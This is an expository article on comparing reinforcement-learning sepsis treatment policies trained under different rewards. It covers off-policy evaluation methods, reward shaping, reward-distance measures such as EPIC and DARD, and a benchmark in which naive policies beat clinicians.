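# Comparing reward functions for treatment policies when each policy was trained under a different reward

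## Treatment policies, rewards and evaluation from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A designer supplies a numerical score for each step, and a learning algorithm searches for the decision rule that gives the highest total. Medicine involves many such sequences (drug doses, ventilator settings, when to start or stop a treatment), and hospitals record both what doctors did and what happened to the patients. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to derive treatment rules from old records. Two reasonable choices of score, applied to the same records, can produce rules that treat the same patient differently. Comparing those rules to find out which score gave the better one requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from work on a single disease.

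### The sepsis problem

Sepsis is severe infection that has led to organ failure. Besides antibiotics, intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They disagree considerably about how much of each a given patient should get. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained to choose both doses. This set-up, usually called the AI Clinician, became the template for the field.

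The training records came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. Each stay was divided into four-hour steps, with the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose recorded for each step. Fluids and vasopressors each have five levels, none and then four bands of rising dose, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible treatments per step. The top bands are broad. In the version that *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reproduces, the highest fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres in four hours.

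The four-hour time step is still common. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. Critics object that a patient's condition can change faster than that.

### Policies, returns and values

The formal framework is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) describes in general terms. In the sepsis setting, its parts are as follows.

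The *state* $s_t$ is the information available to the algorithm at step $t$, usually 40 to 50 items such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* $a_t$ is one of the 25 treatments. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each treatment in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single treatment in each state.

The state has to represent the patient's whole history, which is a strong assumption. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state, and learned a policy. They then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on about 26% of treatment choices.

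The *reward function* $r$ assigns a number $r_t$ to each step. Adding these up over a stay of $T$ steps gives the *return*,

$$G_r=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 18 steps (three days) ahead keeps about 83% of its weight. The *value* of a policy is the return it would earn on average if doctors followed it:

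$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_r\right].$$

Most papers leave out the subscript $r$ because they use one reward throughout. It is needed here because the same policy, treating the same patients with the same results, has a different value under each reward function. Changing the discount alone can change the value. Gottesman and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and stays averaging 13 steps. In their cohort 21% of patients died, so the doctors' policy was worth about $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)\approx 30$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same deaths, it would be worth about 51.

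Training under $r$ means searching for the policy with the highest $V_r(\pi)$. The reward used in that search is the policy's *training reward*.

### Three standard sepsis rewards

The AI Clinician has the simplest reward. Every step earns zero except the last, which earns +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. Survival is an uncontroversial goal, but a record may contain up to twenty treatment decisions and only one nonzero reward, so the algorithm has little evidence of which decisions helped. Luo and colleagues object that the reward leaves out the risk of deterioration, abnormal vital signs and the speed of the disease. It also treats all survivors alike, although Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that two survivors can differ greatly in their complications and prospects.

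Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, filled in the intermediate steps with two measures of how the patient is doing. One is the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, higher being worse. The other is blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Before the last step the reward is

$$r_t=-0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1}=\mathrm{SOFA}_t>0\right]-0.125\left(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1}-\mathrm{SOFA}_t\right)-2\tanh\left(\mathrm{lactate}_{t+1}-\mathrm{lactate}_t\right),$$

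and the last step brings +15 for survival or −15 for death. The first term is a small penalty for a patient whose organ failure is not improving. The second charges 0.125 for each point of worsening and pays the same for each point of recovery. The tanh function squeezes any change in lactate into the range from −1 to 1, so the third term can never exceed 2 in either direction. Raghu and colleagues chose the form and the coefficients so that the intermediate rewards would not drown out the final one.

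With those coefficients, a fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L earns about 1.52, about as much as a twelve-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale. A patient who stays at a SOFA score of 3 loses the same 0.025 per step as one who stays at 20, because the formula rewards change and takes almost no account of level. Anything that shows up in neither measure, such as how independent the patient will be after leaving hospital, does not affect the reward. Tan and colleagues print a different first term, based on the number of failing organs, so the name "SOFA-lactate reward" can refer to more than one formula.

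The third reward rests on NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score 2, a bedside score built from breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness. It runs from 0 to 20, higher again being worse. In the version that Tan and colleagues specify,

$$r_t=-\frac{\mathrm{NEWS2}_{t+1}}{20}$$

at every step but the last, which brings −1 for death and 0 for survival. This reward does respond to level, and it gives the algorithm something to learn from at every step. It contains no laboratory results, though, so failing kidneys matter only once they disturb the vital signs. Death is also cheap. Take a patient who spends two steps at a score of 15 and dies at the third: the undiscounted return is −0.75 − 0.75 − 1 = −2.5. A patient who averages a score of 5 over 17 steps and then survives collects −4.25. By this reward the second stay went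 worse.

None of the three charges directly for the amount of fluid or vasopressor the patient receives.

### Why nobody simply tries the policy out

Gottesman and colleagues point out that one does not experiment on patients without some evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice, so a hospital cannot simply run a new policy on many patients and average the returns to estimate its value. Their own learned policy went badly wrong, tending to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all patients with very high SOFA scores had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Almost no such patients had gone untreated, so the data contained no evidence against the idea that leaving them untreated might work better.

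So researchers rely on *off-policy evaluation* (OPE), which estimates the value of one policy from data gathered under another. Here the data come from the *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$, the clinicians' own pattern of treatment. Researchers have to estimate $\pi_b$ from the same records because nobody wrote it down. The records are also confounded. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often, so the drugs look lethal unless the analysis accounts for how sick the patients were. Every OPE method in common use assumes that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no statistical test can confirm that it does.

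### Weighted importance sampling

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling (WIS), and it remains common. The idea is to give more weight to those recorded patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have done. Patient $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

and the estimate is the weighted average of the returns that those patients had:

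$$\hat V_r^{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_{r,i}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to give each treatment that a patient received. The patient's weight is 8 after three steps and 262,144 after eighteen. If the new policy would never have given the recorded treatment at any one step, the weight drops to zero and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate. The reward affects the estimate only through $G_{r,i}$, not through the weights.

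Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias, but it keeps the estimate within the range of patients' observed returns. Without this step, Gottesman and colleagues got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100.

Besides the assumption about confounding, WIS requires that, in each state, clinicians at least sometimes gave the treatments that the new policy would give. It also requires a good estimate of $\pi_b$, especially where $\pi_b$ is small, because dividing by a small probability produces a large weight. Luo and colleagues found that their model often estimated these small probabilities least accurately.

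When Gottesman and colleagues used a variant of WIS that normalises the weights at each step, the best policy wrongly appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. This happened because the only patients with nonzero weight were those who had received neither treatment, and they had been less ill to begin with.

### Effective sample size

How far to trust a WIS estimate depends on how many patients are really behind it. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

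$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, ESS equals the number of patients. If one patient holds all the weight, it equals 1.

In practice, the effective sample size (ESS) is often tiny. Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, an average of 25 had non-zero we weights under the learned policy. The formula above would give the same number or a lower one. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps against 13 for the whole cohort. The ESS can also be tiny relative to the number of patients in larger databases. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, one policy had an ESS of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS of 1.0 out of 500, both for a policy that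 picks treatments at random and for one of the learned policies.

One remedy is to soften a deterministic policy before evaluating it. Sun and Tang put 90% of the probability on the preferred treatment and spread the other 10% according to the clinicians' habits. This keeps patients who would otherwise drop out of the evaluation, but the policy being evaluated differs slightly from the one the algorithm learned. Even with this softening, WIS for their candidate policies came close to 100, the score for universal survival, where ESS was small, and it declined as ESS grew. Because the highest values rested on the fewest patients, Sun and Tang set a minimum ESS before choosing a policy, though they concede that they picked the cut-offs by hand.

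### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds a model of the future to the weights. Let $\hat Q_r(s,a)$ be the model's prediction of the return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and let $\hat V_r(s)$ be the average of those predictions over the treatments $\pi$ would give. Working backwards from the end of each patient's record, the method computes

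$$\hat V^{\mathrm{DR}}_{r,t}=\hat V_r(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V^{\mathrm{DR}}_{r,t+1}-\hat Q_r(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_b$ for that single step. The first term is the model's forecast. The bracket is the gap between what then happened and what the model had predicted, and the ratio scales that gap according to how well the recorded treatment fits the new policy. Averaging the results for the first step over all patients gives the value.

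The estimator is called doubly robust because, given enough data, its estimate is correct if either the model or the estimated behaviour policy is correct. This guarantee doesn't hold when both are wrong, which Luo and colleagues argue is usually the case in sepsis records. A bad model can also bias the result. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, a weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy above the doctors', but the model behind it was too optimistic, and the advantage disappeared under the estimator that used no model.

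### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) drops the weights and relies on the model alone. It starts with a rough guess at $\hat Q_r(s,a)$ and improves it by repeated regression. In each round, every recorded step supplies a target, namely the reward at that step plus the discounted value that the current guess assigns to the next state if $\pi$ chooses the treatment there:

$$r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q_r(s_{t+1},a').$$

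FQE then fits a new model to these targets and repeats the process until the predictions settle. Averaging the final predictions over the patients' first states, with treatments chosen by $\pi$, gives $\hat V_r^{\mathrm{FQE}}(\pi)$. FQE keeps the policy fixed, whereas a learning algorithm such as Q-learning would use the treatment with the highest predicted value at each next state. FQE also differs from the "direct method" of Luo and colleagues, which models the returns when *clinicians* continue treating the patient.

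FQE needs records that cover the treatments $\pi$ would choose and a model flexible enough to capture the true returns. Where the records do not cover those treatments, the model extrapolates. This does not show up as a drop in ESS, because FQE fits the model to every recorded step whatever the policy. Its estimates can therefore look far more certain than they are. For one of Sun and Tang's four-hour policies, WIS gave 94.9 with a 95% interval from 92.5 to 96.7, which includes the clinicians' 94.1. FQE gave 95.30 with a much narrower interval, from 95.37 to 95.66, which excludes the FQE estimate itself.

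### Two different experiments

Researchers developed these tools mainly for experiments that hold the reward fixed and vary the algorithm. For example, a researcher might train policies with three algorithms on the ±100 reward and ask which policy is best. The three estimates may be noisy or biased, but they all estimate $V_r(\pi)$ for the same $r$.

Other experiments hold the algorithm fixed and vary the reward, which is necessary for finding out which reward to use. Tan and colleagues trained policies with the same algorithm, network design and tuning parameters under four rewards, the three standard ones and a fourth learned from discharge summaries. Any difference between the finished policies therefore comes from the reward. But the policies' scores under their own training rewards, such as $V_{r_1}(\pi_1)$ and $V_{r_2}(\pi_2)$, are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

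## Why values under different rewards cannot be compared

Tan and colleagues explain that they did not rely on off-policy evaluation (OPE) because it estimates a policy's value under one fixed reward. Each of their policies came from a different reward, so they argue that comparing the values directly is "ill-posed", meaning the question has no definite answer as stated. They instead compared the policies by regression on shared clinical outcomes.

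Whether the argument holds depends on which values are compared. A researcher with two policies could score each on its own training reward, score both on one of the two training rewards, or score both on an outcome chosen independently of those rewards. These comparisons have different faults, and off-policy evaluation (OPE) can make the third.

### Two policies and two rewards

Take two imaginary policies. Under policy A, 20% of patients would die, and the average patient would have 4 days free of organ support in the first week. Under policy B, 22% would die and the average would be 5 days. An algorithm learned A from the ±100 survival reward. It learned B from a days reward, which gives one point for each support-free day, plus 15 for survival or minus 15 for death. Ignoring discounting, the values of A are

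$$V_{\text{surv}}(A)=0.80\times100-0.20\times100=60,\qquad V_{\text{days}}(A)=4+0.80\times15-0.20\times15=13,$$

and the same sums for B give 56 and 13.4.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 20% | 22% |
| Support-free days | 4 | 5 |
| Value under the survival reward | **60** | 56 |
| Value under the days reward | 13 | **13.4** |

The bold figures are the policies' values under their own training rewards.

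### Each policy on its own reward

Going by the bold figures, A appears to beat B by 60 to 13.4. Suppose the days reward is multiplied by 10, so that a day earns 10 points and survival earns 150. Every return under that reward grows by the same factor, so the best policy is the same as before. Patient outcomes don't change either, but B now has a value of 134, which is higher than A's 60.

Each reward's zero point is as arbitrary as its units. Under the NEWS2 reward from the previous section, no policy can have a value above zero, because the reward at every step is zero or negative. Under the ±100 reward, again without discounting, any policy that keeps more than half of its patients alive has a positive value. Comparing each policy's value under its own reward would therefore favour the survival-trained policy in almost any cohort, whatever the two policies prescribed.

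Reporting each policy's percentage gain over the clinicians does not make the values comparable, because percentages remove the units but still depend on where each reward puts its zero. Suppose that under the clinicians 24% of patients die and the average patient has 4 support-free days. The clinicians' value is then 52 under the survival reward and 11.8 under the days reward, so A's gain is 15.4% and B's is 13.6%. If the survival reward had instead given 100 for survival and 0 for death, which ranks all policies in the same order, A would have scored 80 against the clinicians' 76. Its gain would have been 5.3%, smaller than B's. Dividing the gains by a standard deviation would remove the effect of both the units and the zero point, but it would still compare improvements in different things.

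### Shaping: one goal, many values

The trouble goes deeper than a choice of units, because two rewards can look quite different, give the same policy very different values, and still express the same goal. The standard result on this concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards along the way to help an algorithm learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a *potential function* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any numerical rating of states. The shaped reward is

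$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

When these terms are summed over a stay, the rating of each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the ends remain:

$$G_{r'}=G_r+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a rating of zero, then averaging over patients gives

$$V_{r'}(\pi)=V_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s_0)\right].$$

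A policy does not affect patients' condition on arrival, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, the average starting potential, and does not change how the policies rank.

Adding a potential of −5 times the SOFA score to the survival reward, still without discounting, raises a policy's value by 40 points in a cohort whose average starting score is 8. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 6 to 3 and who then leaves intensive care alive gains 10, 15 and 15 extra points, or 40 in all. A patient who goes from 8 to 12 and then dies loses 20 points and gains 60, also a net gain of 40. The value of policy A rises from 60 to 100, which under the original reward would have meant that nobody died, and the value of policy B rises from 56 to 96.

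The result depends on the 60 points that arrive with a death, even though they look perverse. If the final state kept a rating based on its SOFA score, the return would include a term that depends on how the stay ended, and so on the treatment. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) analyse this bias for tasks that stop after a limited number of steps in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, and note that maximising the shaped return is then a different problem from maximising the original one. Hospital stays end, so the final state's rating matters. Even adding the same small bonus to every step will favour longer stays, although it does not change which policy is best in a process that never ends.

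The SOFA-lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues is not a shaped version of the survival reward, though it resembles one. Without discounting, its SOFA term, −0.125 times the change in score, would be a difference of potentials except that it lacks the correction at the last step. The lactate term is further from a difference of potentials because its tanh function flattens large changes. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.00 points and each fall adds 1.52, so the patient returns to the starting level with a net gain of 4.09 points, over a quarter of the reward for survival. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to additions that are not differences of potentials. Training on the SOFA-lactate reward therefore gives an algorithm a somewhat different goal from survival, as well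 as more frequent feedback.

In a process with finitely many states and treatments, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and shifting reward among the possible next states without changing the average for any state and treatment (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). *STARC* also cites an earlier theorem that if two rewards fail this condition, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. The survival reward and the days reward rank A and B in opposite ways.

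Comparing each policy's value under its own reward is therefore uninformative, whether or not the rewards are equivalent. If they are equivalent, the difference in value can be any number, depending on the scale and the shaping potential. If they are not, they rank some policies differently, and comparing the two values doesn't show which reward is right.

### Both policies on one training reward

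The next option is to pick one of the training rewards and score both policies on that. The units now match. But if the algorithm really found the best policy for each reward, then for any training rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$,

$$V_{r_i}(\pi_i)\ \ge\ V_{r_i}(\pi_j),$$

because $\pi_i$ is by definition the policy with the highest value under $r_i$. Each reward wins on its own scale. In the example A wins by 60 to 56 under the survival reward and B wins by 13.4 to 13 under the days reward.

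A policy scoring highest under the reward it was trained on is no evidence that the reward is good. A policy trained on a reward of one point per litre of fluid would beat its rivals at collecting those points, whether or not the fluid helped patients. The comparison can, however, reveal a failure of learning. If B had beaten A under the survival reward, either the algorithm had missed the best policy for that reward or the estimates were wrong. Both are quite possible with a few thousand hospital records, so the inequality often holds only roughly in practice. The size of the gap is also somewhat informative, because it measures how much worse a policy does on one goal when it is trained for the other.

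Tan and colleagues say that their use of shared outcomes reduces "reward circularity", but they don't define the term. It can be defined as judging a policy by the quantity its training maximised, or by a quantity built from the same information. In an example of the second kind, an algorithm learns from a reward for falling lactate, and a researcher then judges the policy by how fast lactate returns to normal. The two formulas differ, but any weakness of lactate as a sign of recovery affects both the training and the test, so the test cannot expose it.

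A comparison can be more or less circular. All three standard sepsis rewards end with a term for survival or death, so a comparison on mortality overlaps with each of them, and completely with the ±100 reward. This gives the survival-trained policy an advantage. Whether that is objectionable depends on why mortality was chosen as the measure. Patients care about survival for its own sake, so if training on survival saves the most lives, that is a reason to prefer the survival reward. Lactate matters only as a sign of something else, so it is much more worrying when a comparison on lactate includes a policy trained on it.

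### Both policies on one outcome

Suppose instead that a researcher decides, before looking at any results, to judge all policies by hospital mortality. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 otherwise. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) can estimate $V_Y(\pi)$, the mortality under policy $\pi$, by replacing the return with $Y_i$ in the weighted average. The weights don't change, so the training reward does not enter the calculation. The same method works for other outcomes, such as support-free days. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can also estimate $V_Y(\pi)$ if the reward is $Y_i$ at the last step and zero at every earlier step, with no discounting.

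The comparison is therefore well-posed, since $V_Y(A)$ and $V_Y(B)$ are the shares of these patients who would die under policy A and policy B. Tan and colleagues are right that OPE works with a fixed reward, but that reward need not be one that any of the policies was trained on. The problem they identify comes from scoring policies with different rewards, and it disappears when every policy is scored with the same one.

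*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months before their paper and shares an author with it, Mengling Feng, partly solves the problem. It used WIS to score every policy on a single reward that was written by a language model and not used in training. This makes the values comparable, although a score on that reward is harder to interpret than a death rate.

A well-posed comparison can still be inaccurate. Estimating a shared outcome requires care because the sample behind an estimate may be tiny and sicker patients get more treatment. These difficulties would be the same if both policies had been trained under one reward.

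Shared outcomes also do not always show which policy is better. In the example, A has lower mortality and B has more support-free days. For every 100 patients, B results in two more deaths and 100 more days without organ support, or 50 days for each additional death. B scores higher under the days reward, 13.4 against 13, because that reward counts a death as a loss of 30 points, the same as 30 days. If its survival term had been ±25 instead of ±15, a death would have counted as 50 days and both policies would have scored 19. With a larger term, A would have scored higher. The ranking therefore depends on a coefficient that somebody picked when writing the reward. Reporting the two outcomes side by side lets readers use a different one.

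This is also why researchers need to choose the outcomes in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who preferred B could claim, after seeing the results, that support-free days had always been the main outcome.

### Reward and fitness

Even when policies are judged by mortality, there can be reason to train on a different reward, because training is never exact. If it were, training on mortality would by definition give the lowest mortality. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) provides the concepts for this by drawing on evolution. An animal's *fitness* is its reproductive success, but the animal learns from rewards such as the taste of food rather than directly from fitness. Evolution shaped these rewards because animals that learned from them left more offspring.

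In their framework a fitness function $F$ takes the whole history of a learner in its environment and returns a number. It "may take any form". The reward function $r$ is what the learner sees while it learns. If $h(r)$ is the history that results from learning with $r$, the optimal reward is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F\big(h(r)\big)\right],$$

with the average taken over the environments in which the learner might find itself. For treatment policies, the training reward plays the part of $r$ and the yardstick plays the part of $F$.

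Singh and colleagues showed by simulation that the best reward need not resemble fitness. Their learner spent 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the learner was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

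Rewarding only the absence of hunger, the most literal translation of fitness, did very poorly. The best reward function also penalized thirst, giving a hungry learner −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be small, because when the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the learner avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

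With unlimited experience, the learner would have discovered the use of water without the penalty. The penalty helped because the learner's life was finite. Hospital data are also finite, and the ±100 survival reward is about as sparse as a reward can be, so a reward that includes organ function or blood pressure might well produce a policy with *lower* mortality than the survival reward does. In that case, $\pi_j$ would beat $\pi_i$ on $r_i$ because $r_j$ was easier to learn from, and the inequality in the last comparison would fail.

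Xu and colleagues apply the distinction to intensive care. A robust patient may survive bad decisions and a very sick one may die despite good ones, so in their view mortality is too noisy for an algorithm to learn from it which decisions helped. They take it out of the reward and use it to check rewards afterwards. The argument is plausible, but the grid world can't show whether it holds for sepsis, because Singh and colleagues could run each learner and count its meals, whereas fitness in a hospital has to be estimated from records of what clinicians did.

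The experiment also shows how the wrong measure can distort a comparison. If Singh and colleagues had ranked the learners by time free of thirst, those that ate too little would have ranked highest. Ranking them by their own accumulated rewards would have made the result depend on the numbers in each reward function.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A seemingly simpler approach is to examine the rewards without the policies, for example by adding up a reward over each recorded stay and checking how closely the totals track survival. Xu and colleagues use a similar correlation, with a measure that combines survival and a stable SOFA score, as one criterion for choosing a reward.

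Suppose we add a shaping term to any reward, using a potential equal to $K$ times the SOFA score and zero at the end of the stay. Each patient's return falls by $K$ times their score on arrival. For a large $K$, the returns mostly rank patients by how ill they were when admitted, which predicts death rather well. The returns may therefore correlate much better with survival, even though the best policy does not change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove more generally, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, that when starting states vary, shaping can push the correlation between the returns of two rewards to almost any level.

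Their own measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance, avoids this by removing the shaping first. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after treatment $a$. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the treatment and the next state are both drawn at random, without regard to $x$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. The first stage replaces the reward by

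$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m .$$

The average $m(x)$ contains the potential of $x$ with a minus sign, so these corrections cancel any shaping in the reward. The second stage converts the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards, measured over a sample of transitions, into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. It is 0 between the survival reward and the shaped version that raised A's value from 60 to 100.

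The EPIC distance also gives a bound on the comparison under a single training reward. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$V_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-V_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\ \le\ \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ reflects how much more often the two policies would produce some transition than it appears in the sample. With $\gamma=0.99$, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 times the size of the reward even when $K$ is 1. For treatments that doctors rarely gave, $K$ is very large and the bound is too loose to be informative. Skalse and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only optimal policies, and that EPIC has no comparable bound under their broader definition of worst-case loss. Their alternative measures have such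 a bound but require knowing how states change.

In a simulated maze, a reward's distance from the true reward predicted fairly well how a policy trained on it would perform. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make this measure fail. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Measured on transitions from random movement, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Hospital records are likely to have many such rarely visited spots, because doctors avoid treatments they think are dangerous.

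Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found another weakness in EPIC, which draws states independently and so evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen. In intensive care, such a transition might take a patient from failure of every organ to perfect health within four hours. A hand-written formula will still return a sensible number for it, but a reward learned from data may return almost anything. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

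In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from preferences with one learned from direct scores. Policies trained on the preference-based reward averaged 32.8 points on the true reward, and those trained on the score-based reward averaged 82.3. With transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the score-based reward), while DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050). Wulfe and colleagues caution that DARD needs an accurate model of transitions and works badly where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward. For sepsis, that model would have to be learned from the same confounded records as the rest of the analysis.

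Neither distance shows which policy helps patients. Both are symmetric, so they measure how far apart the survival reward and the days reward are, but not which is better. To judge that, a researcher would have to compare both with a third reward known to be correct, and anyone who had such a reward could use it directly to judge the policies. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards, because several methods that reach the same answer are more likely to be right. Such agreement is weak evidence in sepsis research, because reward designers have borrowed the same few severity scores from one another.

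The distances also don't account for how well an algorithm learns from a reward. Wulfe and colleagues object to judging a reward by the policy it produces, because a bad result may be the fault of either the reward or the algorithm. Separating the two is useful for people developing methods of reward design. But a patient would receive the treatments chosen by the finished policy, which would reflect any mistakes the algorithm made in learning from a limited set of records.

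## Sepsis policies scored under three different rewards

Luo and colleagues trained policies under all three standard sepsis rewards and scored each policy on the reward it was trained under. They were criticizing how the field evaluates policies. Published studies used different estimators, rewards and rival algorithms, and many left out the simplest comparisons, so the best-scoring method in any one paper might have won because of those choices.

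### Ten policies and a count of wins

The experiment used MIMIC-III records with four-hour steps and compared ten policies. Four were trained with reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value for each treatment and picks the treatment with the highest value. The other three algorithms add some protection against overrating treatments that are rare in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of such treatments, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating them during training. A fifth policy was trained with supervised learning to imitate the clinicians.

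The remaining five were naive baselines, rules that ignore the patient's condition. One gives no patient either drug, one gives every patient the maximum dose of both, and one picks between those two options at random. The fourth, the random policy, chooses evenly among all 25 treatments. The fifth, the weighted policy, chooses among them with fixed, unequal probabilities.

Luo and colleagues scored 10 policies on nine metrics. Five metrics estimate a policy's value, using weighted importance sampling (WIS), three variants of WIS, and a doubly robust estimate. The variants cap the weights, average over resampled sets of patients, or do both. The other four metrics measure agreement with clinicians, using the error in each drug's dose and two versions of the F1 score, which reaches 1 when the policy always picks the recorded treatment. They computed every metric on the whole test set and on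 12 subgroups, under three rewards and with five random seeds, for a total of 10 × 9 × 13 × 3 × 5 = 17,550 evaluations.

The paper summarises its results by counting wins. A policy wins when its average over the seeds is the best of the ten for a given metric, patient group and reward. On the whole test set, DQN won most often under the NEWS2 reward and CQL under the ±100 survival reward. Under the SOFA-lactate reward, imitation won more often than any of the reinforcement learning methods.

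Counting wins is a crude comparison because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, and several of the metrics are closely related. CQL's four wins under the survival reward were all on versions of WIS. Imitation had the best score on five metrics under the SOFA-lactate reward, but four of those measure agreement with clinicians, which imitation should do well on. DQN's wins under the NEWS2 reward were all on estimated value, and its F1 score was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 for imitation and 0.20 for never giving drugs.

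### Naive policies that beat the doctors

The plain WIS estimates for the whole test set are below. The clinicians' figures are the average returns in the test records, with no reweighting.

| Policy | NEWS2 reward | Survival reward | SOFA-lactate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −4.39 | 61.54 | 9.47 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −89.05 | −12.25 |
| No drugs or maximum doses | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 |
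| Random | −3.84 | 86.80 | 16.26 |
| Weighted | −3.78 | 86.87 | 16.43 |
| Imitation | −4.22 | 86.66 | 15.49 |
| DQN | −3.79 | 87.62 | 12.41 |
| CQL | −4.10 | 89.37 | 13.84 |
| IQL | −5.83 | 84.29 | 10.24 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 |

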